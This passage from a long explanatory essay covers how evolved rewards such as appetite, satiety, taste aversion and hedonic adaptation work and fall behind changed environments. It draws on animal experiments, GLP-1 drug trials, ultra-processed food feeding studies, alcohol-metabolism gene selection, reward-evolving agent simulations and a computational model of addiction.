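Squaring the distance also makes the animal cautious. If it is 10 units below its set point, a meal worth 2 units gives a reward of 100 − 64 = 36, and a meal worth 4 units gives 100 − 36 = 64. A certain meal of 2 units is therefore better than an even chance of 4 units or nothing, which averages 32. Keramati and Gutkin think this caution is sensible, since a rare but severe shortage can kill.

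With several needs, the formula raises each gap to a power n, adds the results, and takes the m-th root of the total. For a single need, setting n = 4 and m = 2 gives the squared distance. If the animal that is 10 units short of food is also 10 units short of water, the same meal is worth about 23 instead of 36. This fits the finding that one strong need weakens the appeal of things that satisfy another, as when hunger inhibits sexual behavior.

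The model's main result is a proof that an animal collecting as much of this reward as it can is also keeping its body as close as possible to the set point. Let D₀ be the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on the drive after each step. With a discount of γ, the rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …
= D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change its initial drive, D₀, so it gets the most reward by keeping later drives small, but only if the discount factor γ is below 1. Suppose an animal is 10 below its set point. It can return directly for a reward of 100, or first sink to 20 below and then recover, for −300 followed by +400. Without discounting, both routes total 100, so the animal has no reason to avoid starving first. With γ = 0.9, the detour is worth only −300 + 0.9 × 400 = 60.

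The proof follows from defining reward as a fall in drive, so it doesn't show whether brains compute reward this way. Berridge's rats fit the formula only in part. When full, they showed less liking for sweet tastes but not more disgust. So the −4 in the table doesn't seem to represent sugar tasting bad. It might represent the discomfort of an overfull stomach, or the formula may describe the urge to eat better than it describes pleasure.

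### Taste as an estimate

Food takes time to digest, but it is rewarding at once. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate K, how much good a meal will do, and calculates the reward from that estimate. On this account, saccharin is attractive because its taste leads the brain to expect energy it doesn't provide. Their proof holds only if the estimates are right on average.

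An experiment from 1969 separated the estimate of water's benefit, made from its sensation in the mouth, from its real effect on the body. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenter then disconnected that key and offered a yellow one. For some animals the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and for others it sent the same amount through a tube into the stomach. The first group soon switched to the yellow key and stopped when they had drunk enough. The second group never switched, though the yellow key would have relieved their thirst. In a related test, animals received different proportions of their water by each route, and they stopped after the same total amount whatever the proportion. Water in the mouth therefore made pecking rewarding, while water in the body made the animals stop. This means that something that tastes right but does nothing for the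 body can be rewarding without bringing the animal closer to stopping.

### A craving for something disgusting

If reward depends on the body's current state, a new need should make a bad thing attractive even before the animal has experienced it as good. The rats in the salt experiment showed that this can happen when they suddenly sought a lever they had learned to avoid. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested 12 rats. Tubes delivered the liquids straight into their mouths, because rats will not usually drink anything so salty. The experiment had one lever for salt, one for sugar, and a third that predicted nothing.

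After at least 50 pairings of levers and liquids, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs to mimic a lack of sodium, a state they had never experienced. The next day, the salt lever came out with no salt. The rats sniffed and gnawed it on its first appearance, and they pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. They showed no new interest in the lever that predicted nothing, so the injections had not simply made them restless. When they later tasted the salt again, they showed 40 times as many signs of liking as before. After their sodium levels had recovered, the lever stopped attracting them and partly repelled them again.

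Robinson and Berridge model these changes with a factor κ, which represents the state of the body, and add its logarithm to the value the animal has learned. In the normal state κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so a lever with a learned value of −3 stays at −3. If a lack of sodium raises the logarithm to 5, the lever's value immediately rises to 2. Keramati and Gutkin's formula can give a similar result if the lever reminds the rat of the taste of salt, because the rat can then estimate what salt would do for its body in its current state.

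Dopamine responses to salt also depend on need. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the taste of salt normally lowered the firing of rats' dopamine neurons below its resting level, but in rats short of sodium it produced peaks larger than those for sugar.

A change in need doesn't always change behavior immediately. The essay *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* contrasts the salt result with work by psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers later tested the rats when they were thirsty instead of hungry, with neither the lever nor the chain delivering a reward. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had already drunk sugar water while thirsty favored the lever.

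According to the essay, bodily state strongly affects an animal's response to things it expects within seconds, and weakly affects its response to things several steps away. Balleine's work supports this. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing it when they were full, but didn't take the last step of opening the flap to the food. Similarly, a person may open the fridge and look inside before realizing they aren't hungry.

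### Correction by sickness

Satiety can signal that an animal has eaten enough, but not that the food was bad. Poisoning shows only after the meal, often hours later, when the animal has done many other things, so the illness is hard to link to the food. The same problem makes births useless as a reward. Yet a rat that falls ill hours after trying a new food usually avoids that taste from then on, often after a single experience.

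The psychologist John Garcia and his colleagues showed how rats work out what made them ill. They gave rats flavored water while lights flashed and a clicker sounded. Rats that were later made ill avoided the flavor but not the lights and clicks. Rats that received an electric shock did the reverse. Rats therefore inherit a bias to connect sickness with tastes, especially new ones, which leaves far fewer possible causes. The bias makes up for slow feedback, much as the inherited tastes in Samuelson and Swinkels' model make up for poor judgment.

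Cabanac notes that illness can turn a liked taste into a disliked one, and that animals can acquire such an aversion even while asleep or under anesthesia. Because the taste itself becomes unpleasant, an animal doesn't have to work out that the food was poisonous. In *Sensory pleasure* (1979), he counted learned aversions as a further case of alliesthesia.

The correction can also attach to the wrong food. On holiday in Sicily, Dickinson ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine in the evening and threw up. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he could see the stalls, and he gagged when he put the fruit in his mouth. The wine had made him ill, but he developed an aversion to the watermelon, probably because its taste was the less familiar of the two. His walk to the market resembles the behavior of Balleine's rats, since the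 aversion affected him only when the fruit was close.

Sickness corrects only harms that cause nausea within hours. A diet that damages the heart over thirty years never makes anyone gag.

### Pleasure that fades with repetition

Eating a lot of one food reduces people's enjoyment of that food more than their enjoyment of others, an effect called sensory-specific satiety. Berridge found it in rats, which showed less liking for sugar after filling up on sugar than after filling up on milk, and less liking for milk after filling up on milk than after filling up on sugar. Their signs of disgust did not increase. The effect probably helped animals get a mixed diet. It also means that a new dish can lead people to start eating again after they have finished a meal, and people do eat more when a meal has more variety.

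Pleasure also fades over longer periods, as people get used to a better job or a bigger house. Rayo and Becker (2007) argue in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* that this is good design. They treat happiness as a measuring instrument that people use to rank their options. The instrument has a limited range and can't register very small differences, so it works best when its scale is centered on the outcomes that are currently likely.

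Suppose a forager's pleasure can take only whole values from 0 to 10. If each step stands for 100 calories, a patch of berries with 460 calories and one with 540 both round to 5, and the forager can't tell which is better. If the scale instead runs from 450 to 550 calories, the two patches score 1 and 9, but everything above 550 scores 10. So when the forager moves to a valley where patches yield about 900 calories, the scale has to move up to distinguish them, and the 540-calorie patch then scores 0.

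In Rayo and Becker's model, the best reference point shifts over time to match what the individual could achieve. It depends on the individual's own past, which produces habituation, and on how others are doing, which produces envy and pride. Happiness jumps after an unexpected event and then returns to its long-term average.

The argument depends on animals being unable to feel very small differences in pleasure. An animal that could feel any difference, however small, would rank the berry patches correctly on a fixed scale and would gain nothing from moving the scale. The model also shows only that relative happiness would be useful, not that selection produced it for this reason. And relative happiness is efficient only by the standard of fitness. Someone who works for years toward a larger house, expecting the pleasure to last, may be badly served by a scale that resets once they have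 moved in.

Fading pleasure also affects behavior differently from satiety. A full stomach ends the search for food, but a higher reference point can prolong the search because last year's success no longer feels like success. Keramati and Gutkin kept the body's set point fixed, but they similarly suggest that a set point that moves with experience might help explain drug tolerance, addiction and obesity.

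### Where the brakes are weak

Many rewards have no set point. Keramati and Gutkin say their theory covers only rewards tied to a regulatory system, and that they don't know how to extend it to social rewards or novelty. The body has no store of praise to fill, so praise never becomes unwelcome in the way that food does when we are full.

Even for food, pleasure can outvote satiety. To model very palatable food, Keramati and Gutkin add a constant T to the reward, which the animal receives whatever its need:

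reward = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

With T = 8, the meal in the table is worth +4 at the set point instead of −4. The animal behaves as if its set point were T/(2K) higher, or 2 units here, and in the simulations it settles above its proper level. Later sections cover foods engineered to have this effect and drugs that bypass satiety.

However, feeling pleasure only from what they needed at the moment might not have served our ancestors well. Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward?*, built a small humanoid robot that had to find "food" and "drink" (colored balls) before its supplies ran out. Pleasure made the resources it could see more attractive, so it stayed with them longer. When drink was scarce, the robot "died" in four of ten runs. With extra pleasure from drinking, unrelated to need, it died in one of ten, because it drank more while it had the chance. Extra pleasure from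 the plentiful food helped less, with three deaths. Ten runs are too few to make much of these differences, but the average shortfall in the robot's supplies also fell in both cases. Lewis and Cañamero note that such a robot could become attached to something pleasant that does it little good.

### Strengthening satiety with drugs

After a meal, the gut releases GLP-1, a hormone that helps produce the feeling of fullness. Drugs such as semaglutide imitate it and last much longer. Doctors prescribe them for diabetes and obesity, and many patients have said they also lost interest in alcohol. If that is right, a signal that evolved to limit eating can also reduce the desire for alcohol, a reward for which the body has no set point.

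Patients often report drinking less on GLP-1 drugs, but their reports are weak evidence that the drugs are the cause. *Adults started GLP-1 drugs—then noticed an unexpected change in one habit* (Gray, 2026) describes a survey of 2,009 American adults, 368 of whom had used one of these drugs. Nearly half of those who drank when they started said they had cut back within three months. The survey had no placebo group, and people who are trying to lose weight have other reasons to drink less.

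The first randomized trial gave weekly exenatide, an older GLP-1 drug, or a placebo to 127 people seeking treatment for alcohol use disorder. Treatment lasted 26 weeks, and only 58 people completed the trial, according to the review *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)* (2026). Exenatide did not significantly reduce heavy drinking days overall. It did reduce them in patients with obesity, but that result came from an exploratory analysis of a small subgroup. Brain scans showed, however, that exenatide weakened the response to alcohol cues in the ventral striatum, a region involved in wanting, as *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface* (2026) reports.

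Semaglutide has had somewhat better results. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, Hendershot and colleagues (2025) gave 48 adults who were not seeking treatment either low doses of the drug or a placebo for nine weeks. Those on semaglutide drank less in a laboratory session, reported less craving and had fewer drinks on the days they drank. They did not drink on fewer days, and their average alcohol intake across all days did not differ significantly from the placebo group's. They also lost about 5 percent of their weight, while the placebo group's weight hardly changed.

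A larger trial at the University of Colorado compared a daily semaglutide pill with placebo in 135 people over 24 weeks (*GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists for Treating Alcohol Use Disorder*, 2026). CU Anschutz's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Alcohol Use?* (2026) reported fewer heavy drinking days. Hedrih's *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink* (2026) describes a randomized trial in people seeking treatment, which missed its main target. Semaglutide did not reduce how often they drank, but it did reduce heavy drinking days and alcohol-related problems. This may be the Colorado trial, so the two reports shouldn't count as two successes.

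In these results, semaglutide seems to reduce how much people drink at a sitting more than how often they drink. A satiety signal should have this effect, since fullness ends a meal but doesn't prevent the next one. But nausea, a common side effect of these drugs, could produce the same pattern by making another drink unpleasant, and the trials have not shown which explanation is right.

There is less evidence on other drugs. In a trial of 255 smokers trying to quit, 63 percent of those on the GLP-1 drug dulaglutide had quit smoking after 12 weeks, compared with 65 percent on placebo. All participants also took varenicline, an effective drug for quitting smoking, which may have left little room for dulaglutide to raise the quit rate. Among participants who drank, those on dulaglutide drank 29 percent less than those on placebo, though the trial was not designed to test this.

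## How evolved rewards fall behind a changed environment

An inherited reward falls further behind the faster the environment changes and the slower selection follows. The signal of fullness that semaglutide strengthens, for example, evolved when people ate fruit, roots and game. Most people now eat very different food, and selection has had little time to adjust their appetites to it.

### A simple model of lag

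Take a trait that varies along a single scale, such as how strongly an animal likes sugar. In each generation the best value of the trait moves by k, and selection closes a fraction s of the gap between the population's average and the best value. So

next gap = (1 − s) × gap + k.

While the gap is small, selection closes less than k per generation and the gap grows. Once it is large enough for selection to close exactly k, it stops growing. That happens when s × gap = k, so the lag settles at

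lag = k/s.

With k = 0.01 and s = 0.02, the lag levels off at 0.5, which is fifty generations' worth of change. It then stays constant because the trait changes as fast as the best value does.

If the environment changes once and then stays the same, the gap shrinks by 2 percent each generation. It halves in about 34 generations, or roughly 860 years for humans at 25 years per generation. After a century, 92 percent of the gap would remain.

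These values are only illustrative. Nobody has measured k or s for the human sweet tooth, and the result depends heavily on both. People began farming more than 10,000 years ago, or about 400 generations. With s = 0.02, they would have finished adapting to farm food long ago. With s = 0.002, nearly half the gap would remain. So the popular idea that people have Stone Age appetites may hold for only some traits.

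Biologists call this a moving-optimum model. Michael Lynch and Russell Lande in 1993, and Reinhard Bürger and Lynch in 1995, used models of this kind to ask how fast an environment can change before a population dies out. In their work, s depends on how much the animals differ genetically and on how strongly selection acts:

s = V_g / (V_g + V_s)

Here V_g is the genetic variance in the trait, and V_s increases as selection weakens. If V_g is 1 and V_s is 49, s is 0.02. A population without genetic differences in the trait can't follow the environment at all. Adaptation is also very slow if the trait barely affects how many young the animals raise, as with a taste for food that damages the heart at seventy. If the best value for the trait moves too fast, the lag becomes so large that the population can no longer replace itself.

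### How a cue goes wrong

Sometimes a cue stays the same but no longer leads animals to what it used to. Biologists call this an evolutionary trap when animals prefer something that harms them to the real thing, or like both equally. In Western Australia, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. Female jewel beetles are large, brown, shiny and dimpled, and the bottles were brown and shiny with rows of small glass bumps. One male kept trying while ants bit him. Before people left bottles by the road, a male that flew to anything that looked like this would nearly always have found a female.

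Sea turtle hatchlings make a similar mistake. They crawl toward the brightest part of the horizon, which is the sea on a dark beach, so on a built-up beach they may crawl toward a hotel instead.

A cue can also be stronger than anything the animal's ancestors met. Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behavior, called such cues supernormal stimuli. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food. In his experiments, they pecked more at a thin red rod with three white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. An oystercatcher offered a giant artificial egg tried to sit on it instead of its own. The bottles were probably supernormal stimuli for the beetles too, because they were bigger than any female.

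No oystercatcher ever laid a giant egg, so a bird that always preferred the larger egg would have lost nothing by it, and may have benefited if larger eggs held healthier chicks. Suppose a bird's attraction to an egg equals the egg's size, x, while the benefit of sitting on it is 2x − x²/10. Real eggs range in size from 6 to 10.

| Egg size | Pull on the bird | Worth of sitting on it |
|---|---|---|
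| 6 | 6 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 8 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 14 | 14 | 8.4 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |

When all the eggs are real, the bird that goes by size always chooses correctly. An experimenter can make the bird worse off by adding a larger egg. If the added egg is size 14, the bird does no better than it would with the smallest real egg, and if it is size 20, the bird wastes the season.

This is an example of Goodhart's law. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed in a discussion of British monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. The law is usually shortened to the claim that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Size is a good measure of an egg's worth among oystercatcher eggs, but choosing the largest egg from a much wider range selects one whose size no longer indicates its worth.

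Tinbergen made his giant eggs himself, but sometimes another party benefits from supplying an exaggerated stimulus. A cuckoo chick in a reed warbler's nest begs so rapidly that it sounds like a whole brood, and the warblers work hard to feed it. A food company that tests fifty recipes and keeps the one people eat most of is also searching for the strongest stimulus, even if no one there thinks of it that way.

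Non-caloric sweeteners provide sweetness without calories, and contraception allows sex without reproduction, usually because people want to avoid those results. The cue need not be stronger than before. A 2022 review for the World Health Organization found that people who used sweeteners in trials lost slightly more weight, about 0.7 kg, though long-term observational studies linked sweeteners to weight gain. Learning can partly restore the link between taste and energy. Rats, for example, come to prefer a flavor paired with sugar in the stomach over one paired with water.

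Contraception matters much more to selection because it directly reduces the number of children people have. If the wish for children is partly inherited, selection now acts on that wish more strongly than it did when desire for sex was enough to produce children.

### Feeding trials of ultra-processed food

Ultra-processed foods are industrial products that combine food extracts with additives. They include many breakfast cereals, sweets and mass-produced breads. Some writers describe them as supernormal stimuli, and researchers have tested whether people eat more of them.

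*Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) reports the first controlled trial of ultra-processed diets. Twenty adults lived for four weeks in a hospital ward at the US National Institutes of Health, spending two weeks on ultra-processed food and two on unprocessed food, in random order. The two diets offered the same calories and similar amounts of carbohydrate, fat and fiber, and people could eat as much as they liked. They ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kg, whereas they lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed one.

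People did not rate the ultra-processed meals as significantly more pleasant, and they didn't report being hungrier or less full. This makes it harder to argue that such food is simply a supernormal pleasure. Something else must have made them eat more, and Hall's team suggested several possible causes.

One difference is energy density, the number of calories in a gram of food. The solid food in the ultra-processed meals had about 85 percent more calories per gram. The researchers had matched the diets' average energy density by counting drinks, in which they had dissolved extra fiber, but drinks do little to fill people up. To get equal energy from the unprocessed meals, people would have needed to eat roughly 85 percent more solid food by weight. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* (Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis, found that the unprocessed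 meals people ate were 57 percent heavier, so people did adjust how much they ate, but not by enough to equalize their energy intake.

People also ate the ultra-processed meals faster, perhaps because the food was softer, and signals of fullness take time to arrive. *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* (Forde, Heuven and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving 41 people two ultra-processed diets for 14 days each, one with textures that people eat quickly and one with textures that slow them down. The review *Ultra-Processed Foods in Early Life* describes what appears to be the same trial and reports that people ate several hundred fewer calories a day on the slower diet. In an 11-day trial, *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake*, people who ate less because of texture did not make up for it later.

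Protein may also contribute. It made up a slightly smaller share of the ultra-processed diet in Hall's trial, and people ate almost exactly the same amount of it on both diets, as though they were eating until they had enough. Hall and colleagues calculated that this could explain at most half of the extra calories. *Short-term effects of high-protein, lower-carbohydrate ultra-processed foods on human energy balance* tested the idea directly by raising protein from 13 to 30 percent of an ultra-processed diet. The 21 participants ate 196 fewer calories a day over 54 hours but still ate more than they burned.

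A second NIH trial is designed to separate the effects of energy density from those of "hyper-palatable" combinations, such as fat with sugar or fat with salt. Each person eats each of four diets for a week. Interim results from 18 of a planned 36 people, presented in the slides for Hall (2024), *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods*, showed gaps between diets of about 170 to 1,000 calories a day. One diet was about 80 percent ultra-processed but matched the minimally processed diet in both energy density and hyper-palatable foods. Hall said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This scientist studies ultra-processed foods. Here’s what he eats in a day* (2025) that people did not seem to overeat on it.

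If that result holds, people overeat mainly because an old cue has become unreliable, and less because food gives exaggerated pleasure. A full stomach after long chewing used to indicate a fairly predictable amount of energy. Dense, soft food supplies much more energy for the same bulk and chewing, so a person can eat too much before feeling full. Hyper-palatable combinations may also exaggerate the reward, and the interim results don't show how much each effect contributes.

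Other trials have used different people and settings. *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* (Louie, 2026) compares four of them, including the largest, *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025).

| Trial | People | Time on each diet | Calories on ultra-processed food | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
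| NIH, 2019 | 20 | 2 weeks | 508 more a day | Rose 0.9 kg; fell 0.9 kg on unprocessed food |
| Japan, 2024 | 9 men | 1 week | 814 more a day | Rose 1.1 kg more than on the other diet |
| Copenhagen, 2025 | 43 men | 3 weeks | Researchers set the calories | Higher on ultra-processed food |
| England, 2025 | 55 | 8 weeks | 327 more a day, by people's own reports | Fell 1.05%; fell 2.06% on minimally processed food |

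In the English trial, both diets followed national guidelines, and people lost weight on both, probably because both were better than what they usually ate. Dicken and colleagues conclude that dietary advice should cover processing. Louie objects that it is misleading to call the smaller weight loss "excess consumption", as one commentary did. He also points out that 18 percent dropped out while on the minimally processed diet, and nobody did while on the ultra-processed one.

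More broadly, Louie objects that none of the four trials isolates the effect of processing. In Copenhagen, for example, the ultra-processed diet had twenty times as much added sugar as the other diet, and only 5 grams of fiber per 1,000 calories, compared with 19.5. Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026) go further in *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake*, which examines nine trials and finds no adequate evidence that highly processed food causes obesity. They interpret the Copenhagen trial as showing that men lost weight on the unprocessed diet but did not gain any on the other.

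In June 2026, European researchers made a similar case in the journal *Science*, according to the University of Liverpool's announcement, *Experts highlight limits of evidence from ultraprocessed food trials* (2026). They argue that some participants lost weight on unprocessed diets because the food was unfamiliar, as reported in *What if we've got ultra-processed foods wrong?* (Ball, 2026). That explanation doesn't fit the first NIH trial well, because participants rated the two diets as about equally familiar. The Science Media Centre collected replies from other experts. One wanted to weigh the trials together with the observational studies, many of which point the same way.

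*Exposure to processing from ultraprocessed diets and in feeding studies* argues that differences in energy density could explain the results of three of the trials. *Public health policy should be grounded in established evidence that acknowledges uncertainty* adds that a homemade chocolate cake can have as many calories per gram as a factory-made one. Processing may still have effects of its own. *Even when calories and nutrients match, ultraprocessed foods trigger a larger insulin* (Dolan, 2026) reports a trial in which an ultra-processed meal raised insulin more than a closely matched one, though a larger insulin response does not by itself show that people eat more.

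This dispute matters a great deal for food labels but less for the question of lag, because a homemade cake can override an old signal of fullness as well as a factory-made one can. The trials' short length is a greater weakness for the question of lag. In the first NIH trial, daily intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 calories each day. The gap between the diets was still 459 calories a day in the final week, but nobody knows how large it would have been after a year.

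### Selection catching up with alcohol

Fick imagined that people would hate alcohol in a world where the rivers ran with it, and many people in East Asia have inherited something like that hatred. One enzyme in the body turns alcohol into acetaldehyde, which is toxic, and another turns the acetaldehyde into harmless acetate. People with this reaction carry a variant of the gene *ALDH2* that nearly disables the second enzyme, so when they drink, acetaldehyde builds up and they flush, feel sick and have a racing heart. The drug disulfiram, which doctors prescribe to discourage drinking, works in much the same way.

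People with two copies of this variant rarely drink much and almost never become dependent on alcohol. Roughly a third or more of East Asians have at least one copy, but it is rare elsewhere. A variant of another gene, *ADH1B*, speeds up the conversion of alcohol to acetaldehyde. Its effect on acetaldehyde in the blood is harder to detect, but carriers drink less on average. The *ADH1B* variant makes up around 70 percent of copies of the gene in many East Asian populations.

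In 2010 Yi Peng and colleagues estimated that the *ADH1B* variant spread in East Asia between 10,000 and 7,000 years ago, around the time people began to grow rice. Rice can be fermented, so they suggested that the variant protected early farmers from alcohol. In 2018 Yukinori Okada and colleagues found signs of more recent selection around both genes in Japanese genomes, over roughly the past 2,000 to 3,000 years.

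An advantage of only about 1.4 percent per generation would have been enough to raise a variant from 1 percent to 70 percent of copies of the gene in 400 generations, or 10,000 years. If carriers leave slightly more offspring, the ratio of copies with the variant to copies without it grows by the same factor every generation. Over the whole period, that ratio must rise from 1/99 to 7/3, a factor of 231.

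Still, the signs of selection don't show what the advantage was. Drinking less is the obvious candidate, but some researchers have suggested that acetaldehyde protects against infections. Selection may have favored other genes near *ALDH2*, and the dates depend on assumptions about mutation rates and past population sizes. Alcohol was also not entirely new to the first brewers, because apes eat fermenting fruit.

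If the variants did spread because they discourage drinking, selection left the pleasure of alcohol in place and added a punishment, much like the sickness that teaches a rat to avoid a taste. A person with one copy of the *ALDH2* variant can learn to put up with the punishment when everyone else is drinking. Susumu Higuchi and colleagues found that 2.5 percent of Japanese alcoholics had one copy in 1979, and 13 percent in 1992. The variant could hardly have become that much more common in the population in 13 years, so the likely cause is a change in how people drank.

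### Agents that revise their own rewards

Genetic evolution corrects rewards slowly. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) simulates a faster way. Its agents live for up to about 200 seconds, eat plants, reproduce, and learn by reinforcement learning. Their initial rewards are 1 for each offspring, 0.3 for each unit of food, and 0.3 for each coin. The coins are useless, and collecting them takes time and energy.

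The population does well when 10 new coins appear every 10 seconds, but it always dies out at 50 or more, because agents chase coins when they should be eating and mating. Bailey therefore started at 10 and raised the supply steadily past the fatal level. All 80 populations with fixed rewards died out. Agents that kept learning lasted about 50% longer than those that didn't, but they were still learning to collect the same rewards.

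In other runs, mothers could change the rewards that their young inherited. Each mother also inherits an expectation of how much reward she will have had from each source by a given age. If she has had more than that from coins, she passes on a slightly larger reward for coins, and if less, a slightly smaller one. This makes the young of keen collectors even keener, but keen collectors have fewer young, so most new agents come from mothers who collected little. The reward for a coin fell from 0.3 to between 0.03 and 0.04, and 18 of 22 populations survived. Agents in the surviving populations would pick up a coin nearby but would not leave food for one.

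When picking up a coin supplied energy and made reproduction more likely, the same rule raised the reward for coins to its maximum of 1 and lowered the reward for ordinary food. Agents that had never seen coins, and began with a reward of only 0.001 for them, learned to collect coins that helped them and ignored useless ones.

The correction could also come too late. Nine of 12 populations survived when coins were mildly poisonous and the supply rose slowly, but all 12 died when coins were strongly poisonous and the supply rose fast. Bailey describes this as a race between harm and adaptation, which fits the moving-optimum model. However, the two conditions differed in both the poison's strength and the supply's growth rate, so it's unclear which mattered more.

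Bailey's agents revise their rewards between generations, and which revisions last depends on births and deaths. Animals can't generally rewrite their genes based on experience, so the closest parallel is probably culture. For example, parents who have seen alcohol ruin a neighbor's life may teach their children to avoid it. The simulation doesn't show that this method works better than ordinary selection on rewards. In some runs the agents' genes also evolved, but those genes controlled traits like body size and lifespan, not rewards. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, the rewards themselves mutated.

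### What a claim of mismatch needs

Anyone can explain a bad habit after the fact by imagining an ancestor for whom it was useful. Theories of obesity show the danger. In 1962 the geneticist James Neel proposed that genes for storing fat helped our ancestors survive famines but now make people ill. The biologist John Speakman replied that if famines had strongly favored such genes, nearly everyone in a rich country would be fat by now, yet many people are thin. He suggested instead that predators once caught the heaviest individuals, and that after our ancestors learned to defend themselves, genes for fatness spread by chance. Both hypotheses explain why some people get fat when food is plentiful, so we can't use that fact to choose between them.

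A good claim that an evolved reward has fallen behind its environment needs evidence about the past that doesn't come from the habit itself. This evidence is easy to get for the turtles, because anyone can check that the sea is the brightest thing on an unlit beach. It is much harder to get for human diets, which varied from place to place and left patchy remains. The claim also needs an experiment showing that the suspected cue causes the behavior. Shading the lights on a beach sends hatchlings back toward the water, and the trials of texture and energy density provide similar evidence for overeating.

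The claim that selection is catching up with a new harm is stronger if it predicts something that nobody had checked. It implies that populations that have lived with the harm longer should show more resistance. The alcohol variants fit this only in part. They are common in some regions with a long history of farming and brewing, but the *ALDH2* variant is almost absent among Europeans, who have also been drinking for thousands of years. This doesn't refute the claim, because selection can only work with the mutations that occur. But the claim predicts little if every exception can be explained this way.

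Finally, the habit has to lower fitness, and many supposed mismatches have been shown only to harm health or happiness. The feeding trials measured calories and weight over a few weeks, not numbers of children. Severe obesity can reduce fertility, so overeating may well lower fitness somewhat. But much of the harm comes from heart disease and diabetes later in life, after most people have finished having children. For that part of the harm, the selection coefficient s is close to zero, and the appetite could stay as it is for thousands of years.

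## What addictive drugs do to learning from reward

An animal eventually learns what to expect from a food, however rich it is, and then the prediction error is zero and learning stops. Addictive drugs may be different, because many of them raise dopamine through their chemistry, whatever the animal expected. If the brain treats that extra dopamine as a prediction error, every dose will seem better than expected.

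### A surge that prediction cannot cancel

The neuroscientist David Redish built this idea into a learning rule in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004). In his model a drug gives an ordinary reward, which the animal can learn to predict, and also a surge of dopamine, D, which it can't. The error after a dose is

error = max(usual error + D, D),

where "max" means the larger of the two. The error can therefore never fall below D.

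Suppose the drug's ordinary reward is 1 and D is 0.025, as in Redish's simulations. The learning rate is 0.1, with no discounting and no later reward. The first dose produces an error of 1.025, which raises the drug's value to 0.1025. The table compares the drug with a natural reward of the same size.

| Times received | Value of the natural reward | Value of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
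| 10 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 36 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| 436 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 3.41 |

For the first 36 doses, the drug's value is hard to tell apart from food's. Then it passes 1, so the animal expects more than the drug's ordinary reward delivers. With food, this shortfall would bring the value back down, but with the drug the error stays at 0.025, so each dose adds 0.0025 to the value. After about 400 more doses, the animal values the drug as much as a natural reward of 2, though the drug's ordinary reward is still 1.

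The growth depends on both the surge and the "max". If the error were the usual error plus D, without the "max", the drug's value would settle at 1.025.

Redish used the rule to explain why people can take a drug for a long time before they become addicted. In his simulations, agents were more likely to choose more valuable options, so a large enough alternative reward could still draw them away from the drug. He thought this might be why some patients stop using cocaine when a clinic gives them vouchers for abstaining, and he predicted that vouchers would work best early on. Raising the cost of the drug also made his agents choose it less often, but the effect was about half as strong as for natural rewards.

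Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that values in a real brain grow without limit. He tried a version of the model in which each dose makes dopamine 1 percent less effective, for drugs and natural rewards alike. In the worked example, the drug's value levels off at about 1, while the value of the natural reward of 2 keeps shrinking and drops below the drug's within about a hundred doses. So the model can still produce addiction when values are finite, because a smaller reward than expected lowers other values but not the drug's.

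### Tests with cocaine and opioids

There is good evidence for the dopamine surge itself. *Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction* (Keiflin and Janak, 2015) compares recordings from rats working for food and for cocaine. Unlike food, cocaine keeps producing bursts of dopamine after rats have learned the task well, and the effect is the same whether the rat or the experimenter delivers the drug.

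It is less clear that this dopamine keeps causing the animal to learn, but blocking experiments can test this. Monkeys that already expected juice from one cue learned little about a second cue shown with it, because no error was left to learn from. Redish predicted that this effect, called blocking, would not occur with cocaine, since every dose would leave an error of at least D.

Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, tested whether learning that one signal predicts cocaine prevents rats from learning about a second signal. One group heard a tone with each dose of cocaine they gave themselves, and the other group had no signal. Both groups then got a tone and a light together with the drug. When the researchers tested the light by itself, it had become rewarding only for the rats that had not already learned about the tone.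 Learning about the tone first had blocked learning about the light, as it would have with food.

This result is strong evidence against a large surge but weaker evidence against a small one. If D were 0.025, each dose would add only 0.0025 to the light's value once the rats fully expected the drug's ordinary reward, and a short experiment could easily fail to detect so small an increase.

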